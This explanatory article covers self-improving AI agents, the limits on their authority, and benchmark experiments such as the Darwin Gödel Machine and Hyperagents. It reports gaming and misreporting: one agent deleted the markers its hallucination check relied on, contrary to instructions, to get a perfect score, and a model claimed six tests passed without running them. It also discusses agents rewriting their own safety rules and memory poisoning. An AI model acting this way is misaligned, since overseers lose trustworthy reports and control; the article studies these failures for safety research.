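# How AI agents improve themselves in use, and what this does to the limits placed on them

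## How an agent changes itself between tasks, and what limits it

A self-improving AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that keeps something from one task and works differently on the next because of it. It may keep a line of text in a memory file, a procedure it wrote for itself, an edit to its own code, or new values for the numbers inside the model. Developers freeze an ordinary language model after training and then release it, so each new conversation starts from the same place. This is a nuisance in an assistant that works on one person's projects for months, and it is the practical reason engineers have given agents ways to learn in use.

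The idea of a machine that improves itself is much older than the products that use it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) begins with the mathematician I. J. Good, who expected in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". By the early 1980s Douglas Lenat had a program, EURISKO, that edited and tested its own rules of thumb. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EURISKO relied heavily on its user, who read the output and removed bad rules by hand. Research on language models that improve themselves is far more recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. The number found in its main search rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026, though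 the method favours recent work and probably exaggerates the growth.

Researchers often use "deployment-time" for anything a system does after its training, including a benchmark run in a laboratory. Here, "deployed" has its ordinary meaning, so a deployed agent is a product that people use for their own purposes. An agent in a training run, a safety test or a laboratory trial is not deployed, even if its software is identical to the product's.

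### A model and its scaffold

Ren and colleagues write the agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training. $\Sigma_t$ stands for the scaffold, everything around the model that makes it an agent: the standing instructions, the memory and the rules for reading and writing it, the tools, and the control code that decides what runs when. Many engineers call it the "harness". A model that only answers a single question becomes an agent when it is put in a loop where it can look at files, run commands and try again.

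Both the model's weights and the scaffold can change. Changing the weights takes a lot of computation and affects the model's behaviour generally. Changing the scaffold is quicker and usually easier to undo. It also needs no special tools, because a scaffold is mostly text and code in files. An agent that can edit files can therefore edit much of itself unless something stops it.

During a task, the agent also has temporary state, such as the conversation so far, a half-finished plan and the output of the last command. This state strongly affects its behaviour, but the scaffold normally discards it when the task ends, so any improvement that exists only there is lost.

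### One improvement cycle

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent edits a file and runs the project's test command, which fails with a "connection refused" error. It searches the setup scripts, finds that the tests need a local database, starts the database and reruns the command, and the tests pass. Before the session closes, the agent writes a note in its memory file to start the database before running this project's tests. A week later, the programmer opens a new session for a different bug. The scaffold loads the memory file into the text that the model reads, and the agent starts the database first, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

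Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, break such an episode into separate steps and write each as a function. Slightly shortened, their cycle runs:

$$\tau_t \sim \pi_{A_t}(g_t), \qquad f_t = F(\tau_t, g_t), \qquad \Delta_t = P(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

$$\delta_t^{*} = \mathrm{select}(\Delta_t;\ \hat{u}_t, c_t), \qquad A_{t+1} = U(A_t, \delta_t^{*})$$

The first line covers the task and the changes proposed after it. $A_t$ is the agent as it began the task, and $g_t$ is the goal, here the bug fix. $\pi_{A_t}$ is the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, and $\sim$ means "drawn from", because a language model's output is partly random. The trace $\tau_t$ records every command and every output. An evaluator $F$ turns the trace into feedback $f_t$, here a failure and then a pass. A proposal mechanism $P$ uses all this to produce $\Delta_t$, a set of candidate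 changes, which might include the note or a script that starts the database automatically.

On the second line, the selection step picks one candidate, $\delta_t^{*}$, from options that always include "change nothing". The update operator $U$ then commits the candidate to the agent, though it may also revise or quarantine the candidate. $A_{t+1}$ is the agent that begins the next task.

The selection uses two separate quantities, and this separation is perhaps the most useful thing about the formula. $\hat{u}_t$ is an estimate of how useful the change is. $c_t$ is the evidence that the change is safe and that somebody has authorised it. The database note saves a few minutes each session, so its $\hat{u}_t$ is high, but that doesn't authorise anyone to apply the note in another project or let it guide an agent that works for somebody else. Chen and colleagues summarise this as "Utility Does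 Not Authorize Promotion". The warning matters because a designer can leave out $c_t$ altogether and the cycle will still run and produce higher scores.

The source of the note matters too. If the refused-connection message had come from a downloaded package and advised switching off a security check, it would have been a line of untrusted output that the agent saw once. If the agent then copied it into the memory file, it would become a standing instruction. Chen and colleagues argue from cases like this that information that was harmless when the agent first read it can do harm later, because storage and reuse make it last longer and reach further.

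### Retries, lasting updates and changes to the update rule

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that apply more computation to a problem, through search, checking or tool use, from methods that change some state that outlasts the problem. The agent's second run of the test command was a retry, which belongs to the first group. If the session had ended without a note, $A_{t+1}$ would have equalled $A_t$, and next week's agent would have run into the same refused connection. Retries also depend on outside feedback, which the test command gave the coding agent. Chen, Wang and Qu report the influential finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without such feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

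The note is a lasting update: it changes the scaffold and carries over to later tasks, and notes like it can accumulate indefinitely. But it doesn't change the rule that produced it, meaning the whole process by which the agent proposes, selects and commits updates. The agent will keep writing the same sort of note in the same sort of situation, and could write many of them without getting better at it.

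Suppose the agent finds that several old notes are out of date, so it edits the instruction that governs its memory to require dating every note and checking it before relying on it. This changes the update rule. In the formula, $P$, the selection step or $U$ now differs from one cycle to the next, which affects every later note. Ren and colleagues describe the general case through skills, the stored procedures that an agent can load and follow. Most skills act on the task, but a "meta-level" skill acts on the agent's own configuration. Because the agent stores that skill inside itself, it can change the skill too. The limiting case is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a robotics review, makes finer distinctions, with four successive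 levels: improving the learner, improving the learning procedure, improving the improver, and closing the loop.

In practice, a lasting update can be hard to distinguish from a change to the rule, because the same model often does the tasks and writes the proposals. A lasting update that makes the agent a better programmer may then also make it better at editing its own code, even though nobody changed the rule. Experimenters have to measure whether the gain carries over.

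People use the word "recursive" in both a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s, an improvement is recursive when it increases the capacity to improve, and not just performance on tasks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a criterion that one could in principle test. Each system in a sequence must help build the next, and each new one must either need less effort than its predecessor for an improvement of similar size or get a bigger improvement from the same resources. Retries and the database note don't meet this criterion. The new instruction about dating notes doesn't qualify either until someone shows that it makes later improvements easier, since changing a rule can also make it worse.

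In the loose sense, any repeated cycle of improvement counts as self-improvement, so the agent's note qualifies. Some writers also include retries. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that some AI developers use the term for any feedback from AI that goes into improving models, while others reserve it for a process with no people in it.

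Chen, Wang and Qu instead classify self-improvement by what decides whether a change is an improvement. If a fixed, external test decides, they call it bounded self-refinement. If the system can also change the criteria or the process of improvement, with no fixed external standard, they call it open-ended recursive self-improvement. They classify nearly all of the 1,250 papers they survey as bounded. Wen (2026), in a different survey with the same main title, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reaches a compatible conclusion: systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but existing studies do not establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

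### Companies that use AI to build their next model

Most headlines about recursive self-improvement concern a company whose AI systems write code and run experiments for its next model, rather than an agent with a memory file. The company trains and releases an improved successor, while the agent that did the work may not change at all. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper published in October, note that several leading companies report that AI generates most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the independent evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had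 before, mostly because of AI, with human researchers still in control. Outsiders can check only part of this, because in METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### The limits around an agent

The programmer's coding agent works inside several boundaries. A sandbox, a restricted computing environment, may let it write to the project folder but block network access. Approval prompts make it ask before running a risky command, which is safe only if the person reads them, and people who have to confirm every action soon approve without reading. A grant is the permission a user or operator gives the agent to produce certain effects, such as changes to one code repository during one session. The agent can read protected files but not write to them. The evaluator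 determines which changes the agent keeps, though it doesn't block any actions.

It matters whether the agent can rewrite such a limit. In the formula of Ren and colleagues, safety constraints are part of the scaffold's control logic, along with routing and scheduling. This describes many agents accurately, and it is slightly alarming because a rule such as "ask before publishing code", if it exists only in the agent's instructions, is part of $\Sigma_t$, which the update operator rewrites. A rule that the operating system or a separate monitor enforces is outside $\Sigma_t$. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires designers to keep the policy and the upper limit on authority out of the state that the agent can modify, and to ensure that learning alone never raises that limit. This requirement is not evidence that existing products meet it.

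*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between an agent's competence, affordances and authority. *Competence* is what the agent can infer or plan. *Affordances* are the actions the scaffold makes available, such as publishing code through a tool. *Authority* is what effects the surrounding system will permit the agent to have on the user's behalf. The database note raised the agent's competence a little, and a new publishing tool would add an affordance. Neither, on its own, should change the agent's authority. The system can still refuse a request to publish even if the agent knows how to publish and has the tool for it.

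Authority can go out of date without anyone changing it. Suppose an agent replaces its local test routine with a skill that sends the code to a remote testing service. If the old grant covers network access, it still applies, but the user gave it to an agent that ran its tests locally. The authority a task needs can also grow or shrink. Zhang and Zhang observe that this can happen even when the agent stays the same, as when the work moves from editing a file to publishing it, which has a more serious effect.

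Zhang and Zhang accept, up to a point, that an agent which has done well for months has earned wider authority. A good record is evidence that the agent will use its authority effectively, but poor evidence that it will resist a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or that a newly added tool does only what the old one did. The test results and task histories that make up the record also often come from the same session that would receive the extra authority. Zhang and Zhang therefore let such evidence widen an agent's active authority only beneath an effect ceiling, a fixed set of effects that no later evidence can enlarge.

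Every improvement cycle depends on an evaluator, which may be a proof checker, a test suite, a second language model that acts as judge, or a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that evaluators provide from formal verification, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of itself, and observe that demonstrated improvements are larger where the signal is stronger. But even a strong signal measures something narrower than what people want. For example, a programmer wants software that works, but a test suite measures only whether it passes certain checks.

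That gap allows *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the measured signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The coding agent could have responded to the refused connection by marking the failing tests as "skip". The command would then have reported success, and $f_t$ would have looked as good as it did after the actual repair. This can happen without the agent intending to cheat, because a cycle that selects on the score will keep whatever raises it.

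If an agent skips a test within a single task, the result is one bad fix, which a careful reviewer may catch. The problem is worse if the agent records that skipping the connection tests gets this project to pass, because the note will receive a high $\hat{u}_t$ and every later session will begin with it. An agent that can also write to the test files can raise its score by making the tests easier. Write-protecting those files prevents this, but an agent can still write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers.

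## Benchmark experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent can work on its own scaffold much as it would on any other project. Since the spring of 2025, several research groups have built agents that do this and measured the results on programming benchmarks. Most took inspiration from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

### From proof to trial

In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes a program that acts in some environment while a second part of it searches for proofs about the program itself. When the searcher proves that a rewrite is worth making, the program makes it. The rewrite may replace any of the code, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for something better. The machine never makes a helpful rewrite if its benefit cannot be proved from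 the axioms, a limit that follows from Kurt Gödel's work on what formal systems can prove.

A practical agent cannot prove that a change to its code will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new tool for running tests. Even a tool that seems obviously useful to a coding agent has effects that depend on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool tuned to one project may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms for how a language model reacts to a new tool, but it is easy to install the tool and count how many tasks the agent then solves.

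Language models also made it much easier to find changes worth trying. As Ren and colleagues point out, older self-modifying systems had to search through vast spaces of assembly-like code or raw network weights, whereas a language model can read a program and suggest a sensible edit in words. But testing a change supports a much weaker conclusion than a proof does, because experimenters see only how the changed agent did on the tasks it attempted and have to guess how it would do on others.

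### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one deliberately simple coding agent. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files, which can edit a file only by overwriting all of it. The weights of the language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, never change. The agent can change only its prompts, tools and workflow, which are in the Python code around the model.

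Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real issues from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one by changing the project's code so that tests it hasn't seen will pass. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in six programming languages. The system keeps an archive of agents, at first just the original one, and repeats this cycle 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
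2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, in the style of a software issue.
3. The parent implements that improvement in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on benchmark tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive and may become a parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

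A child doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. The choice of parents favours good agents without excluding poor ones. For an agent $i$ with benchmark score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, the weight $w_i$ and the probability of selection $p_i$ are:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i-\alpha_0)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has produced nine working children, its weight has dropped to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be picked. The reason for keeping weak agents in play is that a change can pay off late. In the SWE-bench run, agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, yet they led to an agent that beat all its predecessors.

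To save money, the system tests each child agent on ten tasks first and uses larger sets only if it does well enough. Over the run, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original. Many of the edits behind these gains were mundane. One replaced the clumsy editing tool with one that swaps one piece of text for another. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

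Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are from the smaller set of tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

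The archive makes the largest difference, because without it one bad edit handicaps every later version. The most direct test of self-improvement is the version in which the original agent makes every modification, so that the agents improve but the improver doesn't. It scores about ten points lower than the full system on each benchmark. The modified agents also seem to make safer edits. In the full system, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every modification.

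The full system's higher scores in the table may partly reflect higher spending. One SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without a changing improver cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap on that benchmark is probably not due to chance. But they don't report results for the cheaper versions with twice the budget.

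Some of the improvement carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot using o3-mini had a much smaller advantage over the original when run with other models. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 32.0% and 35.6% for the original agent. Zhang and colleagues read both results as evidence of generality, but a gain of about one point is hard to tell from noise.

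All these scores come from 2025 models. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search whose starting agent, running on the fairly small open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, already solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. A survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), lists several systems above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, the highest at 77.8%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, Liu and colleagues reached 96.9% with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, leaving almost no room for improvement. Both benchmarks are public, so models may have been trained on some of the tasks. The differences between versions of a system are therefore more informative now than the scores themselves.

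### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a goal other than coding scores. They wanted it to evolve an agent that didn't make up tool calls and their results. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history of tool calls in its context, it tended to write out a new call and its result as plain text instead of calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed and explained what each verified, although it had run none.

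The experiment used an automatic check for invented tool calls. The scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call, and a checking function counted this as a hallucination. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It earned up to one point per task for avoiding hallucination and, only if it had managed that, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

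In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2.0 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, and later edits tried various remedies, such as deleting reported tool use from the model's output when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored the full 2.0 after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model had no markers to copy and the checking function found nothing.

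The edit replaced the markers with a neater structured record of the same tool calls, and a comment in the code described the change that way. A busy reviewer could easily have approved it as tidying up. The published record does not show that the model intended to cheat.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, because they had found that this kind of gaming, which they call objective hacking, was more frequent when the functions were visible. They give no rates for the two conditions. Hiding the functions evidently didn't prevent objective hacking, since agent 114 appeared while they were hidden. Although the agent couldn't change the functions, it could edit the code that produced their input.

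The main coding experiment was better protected, because the benchmark's own tests judged the finished code. However, the prompt that asked o1 for an improvement included the private tests for the failed task, so o1 could in principle have passed the answers on to the agent. The researchers read the logs and modifications and found no sign of memorised solutions.

### Choosing what to modify, and on what evidence

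A month before the Darwin Gödel Machine, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) introduced a simpler system called SICA. In earlier work, such as Automated Design of Agentic Systems, a fixed "meta-agent" designed and improved a separate agent. In SICA, one agent both solves the tasks and edits its own codebase, aiming for higher scores, lower cost and greater speed. Its score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. This result isn't directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because the two groups tested on different subsets. SICA always builds on its highest-scoring version. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues imitated this rule in the Darwin Gödel Machine, it scored 39.7% instead of 50.0%.

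Both systems rely on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also be better at modifying agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* challenges this assumption, reporting a mismatch between an agent's own benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. It proposes judging an agent by CMP instead, a measure that aggregates the benchmark results of the agent's clade, which is the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

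Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its children solve 9 of 30, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its children solve 18 of 30. A looks better by its own score. By clade, A has 15 successes in 40 attempts and B has 22, so B is the more promising parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine turns such counts into a choice by drawing a random value for each agent $a$:

$$\pi_a^{C} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s^{C}(a)),\ \kappa(1+n_f^{C}(a))\big)$$

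Here $n_s^C$ and $n_f^C$ are the clade's successes and failures, and $\kappa$ controls how widely the draws vary. Agents with successful clades tend to get high values, but an agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high value too. A similar draw, based on the agent's own results, decides which agent to test next. The system can therefore test agents one task at a time and run fewer tests on weak ones, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a fixed batch.

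*Huxley-Gödel Machine* also proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true CMP of every agent could simulate the choices of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The actual system only estimates CMP from a limited number of tests, so it doesn't have the Gödel machine's guarantee. It still beat earlier methods on both benchmarks with less computing time. An agent evolved with GPT-5-mini and then run with GPT-5 matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. The term "human-level" in the paper's title refers to this comparison with agents that people designed, not with human programmers.

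The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this search method but changes the evidence used for each edit. In the earlier systems, the agent modifies itself after looking at one failed attempt at one task. Liu and colleagues add two kinds of edit that use more of the evidence in the archive. In *reaction-norm mutation*, the agent compares its own attempts at two different tasks and looks for a recurring weakness. In *cross-lineage hybridization*, it compares its failed attempt with one at the same task by an agent from another lineage, then adapts whatever worked without copying the other agent's code.

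A simple model explains why comparison should help. Let $C$ be the set of components that the evidence leaves under suspicion, $M$ the set that are really faulty, and $s$ the chance that the agent repairs a faulty component once it has picked it. The chance that an edit fixes something is then:

$$p_f = s\cdot \Pr_{\ell\sim C}[\ell\in M]$$

Suppose a failed task depends on five components, one of which is faulty. An agent that guesses which one will be right a fifth of the time. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two components with the first, the agent can guess between those two and will be right half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that their comparative edits are more likely to succeed within this model, but they assume that the comparison is sound. If the two failures had unrelated causes, comparing them would lead the agent to the wrong components.

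Liu and colleagues gave the Huxley and Mendel systems the same starting agent and allowed each 200 task evaluations and 24 modifications. On the SWE-bench subset, the Huxley system improved from 68.3% to 73.3% and the Mendel system to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60. The gap was much larger on a Polyglot subset, where the Huxley system improved from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel system to 93.2%. But when Liu and colleagues removed hybridization from the Mendel system and kept its other new feature, reaction-norm edits, it scored 74.6%, slightly below the Huxley system, which has neither. Either the reaction-norm edits don't help by themselves or differences of a few points are noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few repeats.

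The tests on unfamiliar benchmarks are more persuasive. The Mendel agent evolved on Polyglot scored 26.7% on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, while the original agent scored 16.7% and the Huxley agent 13.3%. The evolved SWE-bench scaffold also worked with other models, and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.0% to 75.0%. Oddly, though, DeepSeek is the stronger model but scored 45.0% in the original scaffold, where the smaller Qwen scored 68.3%. The original scaffold probably suited DeepSeek badly, and part of the gain may come from correcting that.

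### An improver that can edit itself

In all of these systems, people wrote the procedure an agent follows to improve itself. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt for o1 is written for coding benchmarks, and no descendant can change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), first published in March, made this procedure editable too.

A hyperagent is one program that contains a *task agent*, which does the tasks, and a *meta agent*, which modifies programs. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself. It starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase, and it has access to earlier agents and their results. The reason for this design is that improving at a task doesn't always make an agent better at modifying itself. An agent that improves at programming may well get better at reprogramming itself, but nobody would expect the same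 of one that improves at judging mathematical proofs.

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 14.0% to a median of 34.0% on the training tasks over five runs. They did better outside coding. In one task the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and its accuracy rose from 0.0 to 0.710. Random guessing would be right about half the time, but the original agent scored zero because it never gave its answer in the required format. In another task the agent wrote reward functions for training a simulated robot, and its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Self-editing roughly replaced some human engineering in these two tasks. When the researchers rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed prompt by hand for them, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the differences from hyperagents were not statistically significant.

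The meta agents had built themselves tools, including a score tracker and a persistent memory. According to one memory entry, generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine them.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested the improver separately from the agents it produces. They let a meta agent $M$ create up to $k$ new agents, starting from a task agent $A$, and measured:

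$$\mathrm{imp@}k = S(A_k^{*}) - S(A)$$

where $S$ is the score on held-out test tasks and $A_k^{*}$ is the best new agent, chosen on separate validation tasks. They froze $M$ during the test, so that it couldn't improve while they measured it. The task was new to all the agents: grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

With $k = 50$, the original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0, while hyperagents taken from the earlier runs on papers and robots had a median gain of 0.630. The researchers transferred the two halves of the program separately to find out which was responsible. The evolved meta agent with the original task agent gained 0.620, while the evolved task agent with the original meta agent gained 0.100. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new task.

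The test is well designed and the result is large, but two details limit what it shows. The researchers chose from each run the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most, so the result describes the best improvers, not typical ones. The starting score was zero because the original agent again didn't produce answers in the right format, so some of the 0.630 comes from reliably getting the format right, which has little to do with grading mathematics.

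Even so, most hyperagent edits fail. In coding runs reported in *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a median of 5% of generations solved enough preliminary tasks, four out of ten, to earn a full evaluation. Adding a model that learned to predict the effect of an edit raised this to 45%. A much cruder change, making the meta agent revise every draft once, raised the median success rate on the preliminary tasks from 17% to about 29%, almost exactly as much as the predictor did. People, rather than the hyperagents, made both changes to the improver.

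### What the agents could not change

The systems gave their agents different amounts of freedom, but each kept some parts fixed:

| System | What the agent could edit | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its entire codebase, including prompts | Model weights, choice of benchmark |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own prompts, tools and workflow | Model weights, o1's diagnosis step, archive and parent-selection rules, evaluation, sandbox and time limits |
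| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own codebase | The rules for choosing which agent to test or modify, the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent, including memory, logging and control flow | Model weights, evaluator, task data, number of iterations, parent selection, a container without general internet access |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | Model weights, search rules, private tests, a container with no network and read-only access to the host's files |

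Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the archive rules fixed because letting agents evolve them would have required too much computation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed for safety, to prevent gaming and to keep runs comparable, and let agents modify parent selection only in a preliminary side experiment. They see letting agents modify the evaluation procedure, the execution environment and eventually the hardware as a task for later research. If agents could rewrite the evaluation, a rising score would not be evidence of improvement unless someone kept a separate test. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* reports that agents' own checks can approve invalid updates with high confidence and that external audits make the process more reliable.

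A fixed evaluator doesn't remove the incentive to game it, as agent 114 showed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the test tasks away from hyperagents prevents leaks but doesn't stop them from gaming the training score. The researchers used sandboxes as a precaution rather than to test them, so the absence of reported escapes is weak evidence about what such agents would do in a poorly secured sandbox.

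### Whether the improver gets better at improving

Self-improvement is recursive in the strict sense only if later versions get more improvement for the same effort. A rising benchmark curve doesn't show whether that is happening in these experiments. If someone generates 80 variants of a program and plots the best score so far, the line will never fall, even if the process that produces the variants learns nothing.

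Some of the gain from scaffold rewriting may not be general improvement. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides the gain into overfitting to the tasks used in the search, extra computation on each task, and a remainder that sets an upper limit on general improvement. In many settings, overfitting or extra computation explains a large share. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses extra computation when it tries a task several times and picks the best attempt. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared scaffold rewriting with methods that use an equal budget for more attempts or longer reasoning. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, summarises the comparison as showing that rewriting may fail to beat these simpler methods and can overfit severely.

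A proper test gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting program and the same budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) collects the few such comparisons, and their results are mixed. STOP (2024), a program that improves its own code for improving code, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In the more recent AIDE² system, an automatically discovered improver scored 0.780 and a human-designed one scored 0.782, with three runs each, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

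The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation comes close to isolating the improver's effect, since it compares improvers that change with one that stays fixed. But the two versions also had different budgets and built up different archives, so the comparison can't separate the improver's effect from these other differences. The system's hand-adapted agents also failed on mathematics grading, which suggests that whatever they had learned about improving was narrow.

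Zhou ran a more direct ablation on text-based games, with three layers of code around one frozen model. The bottom layer plays the game, the middle layer rewrites the bottom one, and the top layer, which nothing can edit, rewrites the middle layer's strategy. Switching the top layer on raised the final score from 46.0% to 65.0% on TextWorld and from 5.8% to 15.8% on MiniHack. It made almost no difference on three sets of held-out puzzles (0.98 against 1.00, 1.00 against 0.96, and 0.36 against 0.34). The first two sets were too easy to reveal much, but the third left plenty of room for improvement. The biggest gains also tended to come in the first of the five iterations, so improvement slowed rather than accelerated.

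The hyperagents' transfer test is therefore the strongest evidence. On a task that neither had seen, the evolved meta agent produced much larger gains in 50 attempts than the original did, and transferring the meta agent alone preserved nearly the whole effect. This meets the strict criterion for one step, because the system improved its own ability to improve. The search procedure and evaluator were fixed, which the criterion allows.

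The experiment doesn't show a second step of recursive improvement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let self-modification continue for 200 iterations on the mathematics task. The runs that began with evolved hyperagents started ahead, but they finished at 0.640 and the runs that began from scratch at 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Convincing evidence of sustained recursion would need a series of improvers, each built by the one before, with imp@k rising from each to the next on the same task and budget. None of the papers on these experiments reports such a series, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

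## Benchmark experiments with agents that keep memories and skills

An agent can also learn without rewriting its code, by storing text such as the note about the test database. This is much cheaper than the two-week searches behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, and a person can read the text and delete lines from it. How much the text helps varies considerably with the benchmark, the model and what the agent is compared with.

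### Two systems from 2023

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a critique of each failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. One task in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug, looked for a lamp and failed. It wrote in its critique that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded. Over repeated trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. With GPT-4, the method raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from 80.1% to 91.0%, but lowered it on MBPP, a similar set, from 80.1% to 77.1%. The agent judged its code by tests it had written itself, and 16.3% of the MBPP solutions that passed those tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, critiques written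 without any tests lowered the score from 60% to 52%. Reflexion keeps at most three critiques and uses them only on the task that produced them, so they help the agent retry that task but don't carry over to others.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs and keeps the ones that work. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes code for it and revises the code after reading the game's messages and any errors. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task. If it has, the program enters a skill library, filed under an *embedding* of its description, which is a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so the scaffold can fetch the five skills that best match a new task. New skills can also build on old ones. The researchers then put the agent in a new world with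 an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as crafting a compass. The library mostly saved time on these tasks. With it, the agent succeeded in all 12 trials and needed about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. Without it, the agent succeeded in 11 of the 12 and needed about 26 to 36 rounds.

### Agent Workflow Memory

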